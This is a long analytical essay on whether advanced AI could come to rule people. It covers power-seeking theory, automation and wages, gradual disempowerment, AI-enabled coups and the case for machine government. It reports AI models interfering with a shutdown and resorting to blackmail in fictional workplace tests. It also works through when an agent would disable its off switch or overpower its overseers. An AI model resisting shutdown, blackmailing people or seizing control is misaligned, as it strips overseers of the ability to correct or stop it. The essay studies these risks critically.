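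Discovering a moral truth may not be enough to make someone act on it. A swindler may understand why fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. The realist's reply succeeds only if recognising a moral reason also moves every rational agent to act on it, and philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether it does.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, so even if Kant is right, a machine could be very intelligent without being fully rational. That wouldn't make it worse at acquiring factories. The Kantian reply is therefore reassuring only if engineers can't build a machine that has this skill but no conscience. Even a machine with both might conclude that it should take charge, if it believed its duty was to maximise human welfare.

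Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, objects to stories in which an AI programmed to be friendly does people terrible harm. He calls all such stories logically incoherent and argues that an AI with that design would immediately detect its own fault. Thorstad makes a more modest point with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible and it gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test its drugs. When Thorstad put a version of this to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it refused to consider infecting people and said that its aim would be to save lives efficiently.

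Language models seem to understand instructions well enough to make Russell's story look dated, since nobody has to tell them that a cure for cancer shouldn't involve giving people cancer. But GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence of what a capable agent would do if it had laboratories and a deadline. A model that learned from human writing can, like the swindler, describe the decent thing to do without being inclined to do it. Loosemore's argument has the same gap, because a machine could detect that its goal isn't what its designers meant and still have no goal of correcting it.

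### The cost of being stopped

The main argument that a machine would seek power is called instrumental convergence. Some things help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals would have reason to pursue them. The simplest example is staying in operation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Other examples are money, information and computing power, which are all forms of power in a broad sense.

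Suppose an agent values finishing a job at 100 units and not finishing it at 0, and there is a 10% chance that people will stop it before it finishes. It can accept that risk, or it can give up 2 units to make sure nobody stops it. Its expected utility, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 × 100 = 90 if it accepts the risk and 100 − 2 = 98 if it removes it. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore remove the risk. It would give up as many as 10 units to do so, which is the probability of being stopped times the value of the job.

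This calculation doesn't include fear of death or resentment of control, and the job could be almost anything. But the result depends on details of the goal. The following variations show this by changing one thing about the example at a time.

| What the agent values, or expects | Accept the chance | Pay 2 to avoid being stopped | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the finished job | 90 | 98 | Pay |
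| Only a job finished by tonight, when the chance of being stopped by then is 1% | 99 | 98 | Accept |
| The finished job, but being stopped counts as 100 too | 100 | 98 | Accept |
| The finished job, but acting against people's wishes costs it 50 | 90 | 48 | Accept |
| The finished job, but one time in ten it would do harm worth −200, and people stop it only then | 90 | 68 | Accept |

A deadline gives an agent less reason to seek power because people have little time to interfere before it, and nothing that happens after it affects the agent's score. Both are true of Drexler's translation system. But if people try to stop the agent during the job, it has as much reason to avoid them as it would without a deadline.

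Making an agent indifferent to being stopped works only as long as it values being stopped and continuing equally. If being stopped counted as 110 and continuing as 100, the agent would do better by getting people to stop it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Even when both count as exactly 100, the agent has no reason to keep the off switch working. If the switch broke and repairing it would lower the agent's score by 2, the agent would leave it broken.

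The last row follows an idea from *The Off-Switch Game* (Russell and colleagues, 2017). The agent isn't sure that its plan is good, and it treats people's attempts to stop it as evidence that the plan is bad. If it makes itself unstoppable, it gets 100 nine times out of ten and −200 the rest of the time, for an average of 70, or 68 after the 2-point deduction for making itself unstoppable. It does better by leaving people in charge, as long as they make good decisions. If they often stopped good plans, the agent could again gain by preventing people from stopping it.

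Avoiding an interruption is also a much smaller step than taking power. Suppose that the agent in the first row can't make itself safe by giving up 2, and can avoid being stopped only by overpowering the people in charge of it. If it fails, they will certainly stop it. Its expected payoff is then 100 multiplied by its chance of success, which is more than the 90 it expects from leaving them alone only if that chance is above 90%. Few agents would be that confident against determined opposition, so a rational agent with a modest job would normally leave people alone.

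If an agent's goal has no natural limit, even a small chance of gaining control over people can justify the attempt. If control would give it the resources for results worth 10,000, a chance just above 0.9% would be enough. This is why Bostrom's examples have goals such as making as many paperclips as possible or, in a passage that MIRI quotes, calculating the decimals of pi. Pi has infinitely many decimals, and more computers would calculate them faster.

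### From useful to pursued

Thorstad thinks that writers on the subject often fail to distinguish three claims. The first and weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals. The second is that many agents would pursue power. The third, which is much stronger, is that they would pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Step 4 depends on the second claim, while the kind of takeover Bostrom fears would require the third to be true.

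Thorstad's own example is money. It would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The agent that loses 50 by acting against people's wishes is like him. An agent with several goals will sacrifice one only if it gains enough on another, so anyone who predicts a takeover has to show that the machine would value people's freedom very little, not just that power is useful.

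Thorstad doesn't deny that developers will build agents with slightly wrong goals, but he says no one has shown that the flaws will be large enough to be dangerous. A machine that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea, for example, would have a flawed goal, but no one would worry about it.

### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove that agents would tend to seek power. The best-known result comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and gives less weight to rewards that come later. They define the power of a state as roughly the average reward that an agent could get from there on, if it acted perfectly, over all the reward functions it might have. In Thorstad's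 simplified presentation the formula is

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here s is the current state, R is the reward function, and V* is the best total reward that an agent starting in s could collect. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because power concerns only what the agent can still affect. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

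For example, suppose an agent can either enter a shutdown state, where it stays forever, or walk into a hall with doors to three rooms and stay forever in whichever it picks. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 0.5, the average of one such number. The power of the hall is 0.75, the average of the largest of three such numbers, because the agent can choose the room with the highest reward.

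Four different rewards can be assigned to the shutdown state and the three rooms in 24 ways. The shutdown state gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 a patient agent goes into the hall. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result. If the possible futures that follow one choice include a relabelled copy of those that follow another, then at least as many ways of reshuffling the rewards favour the first choice as the second. This holds only if the agent can't reach either set of futures by some third choice.

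The theorem is about agents that act perfectly, and real systems don't. It is also based on counting reward functions, which doesn't show which ones developers will produce. In the small case, six of the 24 orders give an agent that shuts itself down, and a developer who wanted such an agent would aim for one of those. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

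Thorstad objects that even the proved part doesn't imply a takeover. Its most natural use is to show that an agent already set on disempowering people would resist being switched off, but it doesn't explain why an agent would want to disempower them. In this theory, "power" means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent whose goal was to save the whales would also seek it.

He also shows that the counting argument can lead to an implausible conclusion. He replaces the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" that the agent can never leave, made up of 97 connected states in which it only counts sheep. Since there are just three rooms off the hall, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 97% of the possible orders. By the same reasoning, nearly all agents would go there, and people could make machines harmless by telling them about Dreamland.

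A defender of the theorem could reply that the sheep-counting states are much the same, so a sensible agent would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting. If an agent's real values decide whether 97 states matter more than one, they also decide whether it minds being shut down, and the number of states is little help in predicting that. Similarly, most ways of shuffling a vegetarian's tastes would have her order meat, but she orders according to the tastes she actually has.

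J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory instead of Markov models. He found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be more likely than not to favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that protect its present desires, and choices that give it more options later. He didn't find a bias towards acquiring resources. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argued that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to deal with. Gallow concluded that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of a catastrophe.

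Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the original idea. He measures an agent's power by the range of "lotteries" it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first, because it loses nothing and may prefer one of the extra lotteries. If the first position extends the range in every direction, as more money or energy might, almost any agent with a goal will choose it.

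Tarsney's result applies to survival, with a little idealisation. An agent that survives can still do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, and it usually has other options too. The result also implies that agents would take some risk to gain power that extends their options in every direction. If an agent expects a value of 0.6 from its present position and 0.7 from a stronger one, and the worst outcome is worth 0, it should try to reach the stronger position if the chance of the worst outcome is below one in seven.

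Gallow had warned that such results can be trivial, because some definitions of power make it obvious that having more is useful. Tarsney accepts that his proofs are elementary and that real choices seldom fit them, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. A company that buys a factory, for example, can no longer spend that money on something else. He also proves that no measure of power that works for every goal can rank all the options an agent might face. So in many situations, nobody can use an agent's interest in power to predict what it will do without also knowing its goals.

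Agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power are an important exception. An agent would give up very little by taking control of everything, so the trade-offs that make ordinary choices hard to predict mostly disappear. The argument for power-seeking is therefore weakest for the systems people use now, which work under supervision on limited tasks, and strongest for the superintelligence that Bostrom had in mind. A machine that did all human work better than people might still fall well short of that superintelligence.

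Tarsney and Thorstad also disagree less than they seem to. Tarsney defends only a default tendency to seek power, and is unsure how hard it will be to train out. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives one reason for concern. Developers can penalise an agent when they see it gaining power it shouldn't have, but gaining power often brings results that they reward. An agent trained this way might learn to gain power where nobody is looking.

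### What agents have done so far

For years, simple systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend. Thorstad describes one that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red brick, so it turned that brick on end. Neither system did anything like seeking power, but both show that a system can optimise the measure its designers chose without doing what they intended.

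Language models behave more like agents when people train them to win. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports a 2023 experiment in which the models trained to maximise reward in a set of games took the most power-seeking actions. That fits the theory, but a game may reward power, as chess rewards taking pieces, in which case a model that learns to play well is doing what its trainers asked.

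In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested whether models would let people shut them down. It gave them a series of problems to solve and warned them that a shutdown was coming. Some interfered with the shutdown so that they could keep working, though much less often when their instructions explicitly told them to allow it. The same year, Anthropic put models from several developers into fictional workplace scenarios in which a company was about to replace them or had changed its goals. Some of the models resorted to blackmail. The researchers had designed these scenarios to leave few acceptable options, so the results show that models can act this way under pressure but are weak evidence of how often they would in ordinary use.

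Palisade's results fit the theory of instrumental convergence. Some models interfered with a shutdown that would have kept them from finishing a narrow task, although nobody had given them the goal of staying on. But plain instructions made this much rarer, so some models may have treated finishing the problems as the more important of two instructions.

Anthropic's results weaken the reassurance that Thorstad draws from GPT-4o. Some of the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway so, like the swindler, they could describe decent behavior without practicing it.

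Still, this behavior falls well short of a wish to rule. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its problems has no use for further control once it has finished, and it never has a reason to make decisions for the people who set the problems. The blackmail was aimed at one decision by one company. An agent that wanted to rule, or needed to for some open-ended goal, would have reason to keep resisting after its task was over, to gather more resources than any task required, and to make itself hard to remove. Evaluators could look for this pattern across many unrelated tasks, where a wish to finish one of them would not explain it.

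## How the automation of all work could take power from people

Machines could gain power without seeking it. People whose work others need can threaten to stop working unless they get something in return, such as better pay or a vote. If machines did all the work, nobody would have to take that threat seriously. People would then have to rely on their property, their votes, and laws that kept humans in charge of decisions.

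### Wages when machines can do the last task

Korinek and Suh, who divide human work into small "atomistic" tasks, built a model of what automation would do to wages. In the model, the economy needs every task, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. A restaurant that doubles its cooks but has no waiters won't serve twice as many dinners. People can do all the tasks, and machines can do those below a certain level of complexity, which rises as technology improves. If machines do a share Φ of the tasks and people do the rest, output is

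$$Y = A\left[\Phi^{\frac{1}{\sigma}} K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\Phi)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}} L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here K is the quantity of machines and other capital, L is the quantity of labour, and A is the general level of productivity. The number σ, which is below 1, measures how easily one task can make up for another. The wage is the extra output that one more unit of labour would produce.

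The table shows the results for an economy with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, if A is 1 and σ is 0.5.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output per unit of labour | Wage | Share of output that goes to workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| All | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

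Automation helps workers at first. Machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest, where their work becomes more valuable because the other tasks depend on it. In this example the wage peaks when machines can do about 70% of the tasks. After that, too many workers compete for too few tasks. Once machines can do about 91%, labour is so plentiful that some people do the same tasks as machines, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. In one of Korinek and Suh's own examples, where tasks are harder to substitute for one another, wages start to fall sharply when machines can do about 83% of the tasks, and lose about 85% of their value.

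The last task matters even more if the stock of machines keeps growing. If only people can do the final 1% of tasks and machines are practically unlimited, that 1% limits the output of the whole economy, and with the same σ the wage can approach 10,000 times its original level. Once machines can also do that 1%, the wage drops back to 1, however many machines there are. Korinek and Suh prove that this collapse follows full automation no matter how much people save and invest.

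In the model, the collapse takes wages to 1, not to zero, and 1 is what people would earn if machines could do nothing. If machines also speed up innovation, A rises and wages rise with it. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, growth eventually stalls and workers do worse. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation down could bring workers large gains, though the economy would give up a growing part of its possible output.

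A single job illustrates the reason for the collapse. Suppose a machine can do an hour's work for $2, including electricity and repairs. An employer has no reason to pay an equally productive person more than $2 an hour for that work, or to pay someone half as productive more than $1. If a newer machine does the work for 50 cents, the $2 limit falls to 50 cents. A strike won't raise the limit, because the employer can rent more machines.

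This ceiling applies only if machines are cheap as well as capable, as step 1 requires. A system that met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI but cost five times as much as the people it matched would not lower their wages.

### Some wage, but perhaps not enough to live on

Many economists would reply that people can find work even if machines are better at everything. This reply rests on the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817. He explained why Portugal might buy cloth from England even if Portugal could make both cloth and wine with less labour than England could. A machine that spends an hour on one job can't spend that hour on another, so it makes sense to use machines where their lead over people is greatest and leave other work to people.

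For example, suppose a machine can write 100 legal summaries or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one summary or cook two meals. The machine is 100 times as fast at summaries but only ten times as fast at cooking. Ten people can cook 20 meals in an hour, which lets one machine write 100 more summaries instead of cooking, so their work is worth an hour of machine time. Each cook can earn up to $20 for that hour if machines are scarce and an hour of machine time costs $200, but only up to 20 cents if it costs $2.

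So there is always some wage at which it pays to hire a person, at least if managing people costs nothing, but the principle of comparative advantage doesn't determine how high that wage will be. As long as machine time sells for far more than it costs to provide, companies will build more machines, and competition will push the price down towards the cost. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some farm work after tractors arrived, but farmers got rid of most of them because a horse isn't worth keeping if its work is worth less than its feed.

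A wage of twenty cents an hour might be enough to live on if machines made food and housing almost free. But crops compete with data centres and solar farms for land and energy. If the owners of machines can pay more for a field than the people who eat what grows there, food could become more expensive while nearly everything else gets cheaper. People would not have to compete with machines for jobs that customers or the law reserve for people, but these jobs would protect most workers only if there were enough of them.

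### Owning the machines

Low wages don't have to mean poverty, because people may own the machines. In the last row of the table, output is 11 times what it was at the start, and capital earns 10 of the 11 units. A household with an average share of the capital would be far richer than before, even without its wages, while one with no capital would get only the wage of 1. Korinek and Suh's basic model has one household that owns everything, so it can't show how many real households would be in each position.

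Most people live mainly on wages. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) report in *Gradual Disempowerment* that labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A government could try to replace wages with income from ownership, such as the "universal AI dividends" that Stiefenhofer (2025) proposes in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*. Such a policy would be easier to win while people can still strike for it than after their wages have gone.

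People could also become richer and still lose economic influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment". If human spending grew by 3% a year and the whole economy grew by 20%, people would be spending about 80% more after 20 years, but their share of all spending would have fallen from 100% to less than 5%. Most of the economy would then serve other customers. These might include companies that keep reinvesting their profits in more machines, although shareholders could stop this by demanding dividends. They might also include machines that own property, but lawmakers could forbid that.

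"Absolute disempowerment" means that people can no longer afford what they need to live, even in an economy that looks rich. Owning machines would protect them from this as long as courts and police enforced their property rights. Their security would therefore depend on governments continuing to care what happened to them.

### Why governments need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their people partly because they need them. Governments tax what people earn, recruit soldiers and police from the population, and rely on officials to carry out their decisions. A state that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues take this argument from the historian Charles Tilly and suggest that investment in education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies.

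A government that needs people is also limited in what it can do to them. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers who had orders to fire on demonstrators mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days. An army of obedient machines would have kept firing. Taxpayers also have influence, because they can leave. Suppose taxes on wages bring in $60 of every $100 a government collects. If a tenth of its workers emigrate, it loses $6. If machines do nearly all the work and taxes on wages bring in only $2, the same emigration loses it 20 cents.

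Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for countries that live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Their rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and have less reason to invest in their people. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that machines able to replace workers would also give governments and companies less reason to invest in people.

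Some historical cases cast some doubt on the idea that people get power from being needed. Plantation owners needed enslaved workers but controlled them by force and gave them no rights. Workers gain influence from being needed only if they can refuse to work. People can also have influence without working, because they don't need a job to vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. In Botswana, whose government relies heavily on diamonds, voters in 2024 removed the party that had governed since independence in 1966.

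These examples show that people can keep political power without supplying most of the government's money, but not that they could keep it if the government didn't need them for anything. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and in both countries the soldiers, police and officials are still people. Pensioners also have allies among younger voters, who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves.

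If machines replaced soldiers and officials, much would depend on whose orders the machines followed. A machine wouldn't mutiny out of sympathy for a crowd. But its builders could make it refuse orders from a president who had lost an election, and, unlike a person, it would have no family for anyone to threaten. Such machines might defend a constitution more reliably than people do if legislators required this safeguard and independent inspectors could confirm that it worked.

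Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution could make people dependent in a new way. If a government taxed machines and paid everyone an income, low wages would no longer threaten people, but they would need the government far more than it needed them. Shares owned outright might give people more independence than a monthly payment that ministers could cut. Either way, people would need courts that the government obeyed.

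A government that no longer needed its people might neglect or oppress them, but machines would rule only if people also lost control of the decisions.

### How decisions could pass to machines

Suppose two ports compete for the same container ships, and both use machines to schedule unloading. At one port, human planners approve every schedule. The other skips this check and unloads ships a day sooner. Shipping companies move to the faster port, so the slower one stops checking too. Neither port then has much reason to train new planners. After 20 years the last experienced planners retire, and nobody at either port could take over if the machines stopped.

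Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition throughout the economy and between countries. Companies and countries that insist on close human oversight may fall behind rivals that don't. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning a skill because they expect machines to take it over. In the port example, young people might stop training as planners before the machines were ready, and the resulting shortage would give both ports another reason to use machines.

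Some delegation of this kind has begun. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), some companies and consumers started using AI agents in 2026 to contact suppliers and negotiate contracts. David Krueger, a coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the newspaper that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including decisions about whom to kill in war. A company can still stop using an agent that negotiates badly, so these examples show the first stage, when people could easily stop delegating.

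People aren't always ruled by those they depend on. People in cities depend on farmers for food, but farmers don't rule them, because farmers compete with one another, buyers notice when food is bad, and governments regulate farming. People could likewise depend on machines in general and still control them, if they could choose between rival systems and judge the results. Some results are easy to judge, such as how many ships a port unloads. It is much harder to tell whether a machine's foreign policy is working, because nobody can see what would have happened under a different one.

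Institutions can also require people to make the important decisions. A national law that did this would bind every port in the country, so no port would lose trade to a domestic rival by obeying it. Foreign rivals would still have an advantage, so such laws would be hardest to keep in export industries, finance and war. Courts and welfare offices face much less pressure from foreign rivals. If human review cost $50 a case, reviewing a million welfare claims a year would cost $50 million, which a country made rich by machines could easily afford. But the money would be wasted if the reviewers approved whatever the machine recommended.

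Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that strengthens the trend but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse it. In their account, society slides towards disaster with little resistance. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening, disagree about what it means and organise against it. Their fears could cause serious conflict before machines could replace everyone, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI.

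Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that companies which profit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that governments with powerful surveillance could prevent protests. This suggests that resistance might fail, but not that people wouldn't try it. Jedlička gives no reason to think it would succeed. Resistance would have the best chance while employers and governments still needed people.

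Governments can still overrule AI companies. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute's median expert gave an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such measures wouldn't keep workers such as port planners in their jobs, but they do count against the idea that governments won't intervene.

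### Robots as workers and voters

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a much more extreme loss of control, as a possibility to avoid rather than a prediction. In the scenario, language models take over business correspondence, then humanoid robots become cheap and common, and people befriend them. Many of the robots argue that they are sentient, because people have trained or asked them to, and more and more places give them legal rights. Politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, and eventually some countries let the systems stand for election.

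By 2030 in this story, fleets of unionised robots are working as legal persons. They pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. Robots soon do almost all the work, buy most of what the economy produces and outnumber human voters. Landowners replace farms with solar panels because the panels are more profitable, and most of the remaining people starve, although nobody set out to kill humanity.

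The robots in this scenario need not have minds, as long as enough people believe they do. Even if step 3 is false, widespread belief in it could help bring machines to power.

The scenario also depends on legislators making several unusual choices, each of which they could refuse to make. Giving robots the vote would be the strangest, because companies could then manufacture voters. If a country with 50 million human voters gave the vote to one million robots, and the number of robots doubled every year, robots would be in the majority after six years. Human voters could foresee this, and parties that relied on their support would have good reason to oppose the change. Robots without votes might still outbid people for land, but people could then tax the robots' owners or reserve land for farming.

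### When a few people control the machines

The passage that Joy quoted also describes a future in which a small elite keeps control of the machines. Until now, anyone trying to seize a country has needed many people to guard buildings, run ministries and arrest opponents, and any of them might refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could make these helpers unnecessary. A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. A developer might also build secret loyalties into systems that others use, or keep the most powerful systems for itself.

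Critch and Tsimerman describe companies whose robots can mine, manufacture and build more robots without outside help. The employees come to trust their company more than the state to protect them, and fighting breaks out between robotics companies and governments. People choose to fight this war, which the machines make possible.

In these cases, people would rule rather than machines, because the elite could still replace the machines. The elite's subjects might notice little difference, but to prevent this outcome, people would have to address a different danger. Perfectly obedient machines would reduce the risk of machines resisting their owners, but they would also be an ideal army for an owner who wanted to seize power. Preventing a coup would require machines to refuse some orders, even from the people in charge, and no single person should be able to change which orders they refuse.

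People who try to measure the loss of power can also confuse machines with their owners. Stiefenhofer proposes a "power shift" index, the share of all income that goes to AI labour and AI-owned capital. But someone usually owns the machine that earns the income. The index could be 90% in a country where one family owns every machine, or in one where every citizen has an equal share. In the version of his model that uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics, the index also depends only on fixed exponents, so it stays the same however many machines the economy adds and can't measure the gradual shift he describes.

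An elite could lose control too. A dictator who had dismissed his generals and economists would have to rely on the machines to judge their own advice. If he could no longer govern without the machines or replace them, he would be as dependent on them as his subjects, and the machines would rule through that dependence.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters don't expect human work to disappear within the next few decades, even if AI progresses quickly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts of US labour-force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work. In a scenario of rapid progress, where AI systems surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or around ten million lost jobs, to AI.

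The share of adults outside the workforce would rise from 38% to 45%, which is a large change but not a new kind of society. The scenario doesn't have machines doing all the work, so this isn't a forecast of what would happen under step 1. Participation is also a poor guide to pay, because people who can't afford to stop may keep working as wages fall. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it would arrive.

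The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. A standard index now classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that there would be at least four, and a 5% chance that there would be at least five.

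Readers can't multiply this by the chance of rapid progress to get an overall probability, because the panel didn't estimate that chance directly. The widely quoted figure of 23% is a forecast of the panel's later opinions. According to a correction to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched the rapid scenario.

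Authoritarian governments are run by people, so the democracy forecast is more about elite control than rule by machines. AI researchers also seem to worry more about people misusing AI. Portfolio reports that in AI Impacts' latest survey, around 70% thought authoritarian regimes using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

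IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study by MIT researchers in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. The experts estimated that, even with cost-effective precautions, five of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. These included the centralisation of power and a combined category of inequality and unemployment. But "catastrophic" covered anything from $100 billion in losses to civilisation-scale damage to democracy, so an expert could think catastrophic harm from unemployment was likely without expecting people to lose control of their government.

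AI Impacts asked researchers to estimate the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio reports that the median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest round, when the average was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 16.2% for 2023. Across three versions of the question in the latest round, about half of the researchers gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

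These are opinions about something that has never happened, so there is no track record by which to judge them. The survey's low response rate is another reason for caution, and the answers depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of an event at Harvard asked the audience a similar question, the average answer was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and the organisers had slightly changed the wording. In another study, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, but a researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something likelier.

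Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts framed the question in its 2023 survey. The wording is a particular problem for anyone interested in machine rule, because it combines extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who sees a 10% chance that machines will kill everyone could give the same answer as one who sees a 10% chance that people will live comfortably with no say in how machines govern them.

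## Would rule by rational machines be a dystopia?

Step 6, the claim that rule by machines would be bad, depends on whether people who live in comfort but have no say in how machines govern them have bad lives. This is harder to decide than whether they are better off than people whom machines have killed, which they clearly are. In most fictional dystopias the rulers are cruel or stupid. Machines that did all human work better than people would presumably be better government ministers too, and a few writers have argued that people should want machines to do that job.

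### The case for machine rule

*Machine Ruling* (Chen, 2015) proposes handing management and government to a network of computers, sensors and robots. Chen argues that machines have no greed, fear or selfishness and can take in far more information than a person can. A human manager can supervise a few dozen people at most, so governments need layers of officials, who may hide information or apply the same policy differently to different people. Machines could deal with everyone directly. They could also copy their memories into new machines, whereas each human generation has to learn everything again. Chen doesn't think the machines would have minds, and describes them as calculating and remembering better than people but unable to think as people do.

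*The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence* (Bartlett 2016) concentrates on the faults of human rulers. Most people can keep only five to nine unrelated items in mind at once, and Bartlett doubts that anyone with such a memory can understand a world of nearly 200 countries. He also thinks that psychologically normal people enjoy belonging to a group and fighting other groups, and that elections exploit this. Machines would learn faster from their mistakes. If a driver dies because he didn't notice a car coming the wrong way, nearly all other drivers learn nothing, but a network of driverless cars could pass the lesson to every car.

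Some of these points are weaker than they look. A foreign minister doesn't have to keep 200 countries in her head, because her ministry has files, specialists and embassies. A network that shares every lesson also spreads mistakes, so if it wrongly concluded that people who often move house are committing benefit fraud, every office in the country could stop their payments by the next morning. And a machine can act as a greedy or frightened person would without feeling greed or fear, as some models did when they resorted to blackmail in fictional workplaces created by Anthropic.

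In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers called the Machines run the world economy, and war and hunger have ended. Their builders designed them never to harm a human being or let one come to harm. When small faults appear, such as a surplus of steel and a canal that falls behind schedule, the head of the world government investigates. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, works out that the Machines caused the faults deliberately, and that some of their opponents lost jobs or influence as a result. The Machines have concluded that humanity would suffer without them, so they protect themselves while doing as little harm to individuals as they can. The head of the government is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that humanity never had a say, because economic and social forces that nobody understood had always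 decided its future.

Calvin is partly right that people have not controlled wars and slumps. But people have sometimes changed their future on purpose. They abolished slavery, for example, by arguing with those who defended it. Asimov's Machines quietly remove the people who would start such an argument from influential posts. Asimov lets readers know that the Machines are right, but his characters can see only that life is good. They cannot find out whether another policy would have made it better.

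### Choosing the ruler's goal

A ruler that is rational in the instrumental sense is good at reaching its goals, and Bostrom argues that great intelligence could go with almost any goal. Someone therefore has to choose the ruler's goals. In Chen's design, people set the first ethics and goals, and the machines later take over the management. Chen lists finding the "correct" ethics and goals among the unsolved problems. Bartlett sets aside the debate over what good government is, though he assumes it is at least intelligent and efficient.

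Much of politics is about which goals to pursue. Suppose a health budget can save either 100 people aged 70, who would each live about 15 more years, or 60 ten-year-olds, who would each live about 70 more. A ruler trying to save the most lives would choose the older group, while one trying to save the most years of life would choose the children, because that gains 4,200 years instead of 1,500. A machine could calculate all these numbers correctly, but that wouldn't determine which total it should maximise.

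One reply is that the machine should find out what people want and do it. But people's wishes may not combine into a single ranking, even if the machine knows them perfectly. Suppose three voters have to decide what to do with a valley.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Farmland | Reservoir | Forest |
| Ben | Reservoir | Forest | Farmland |
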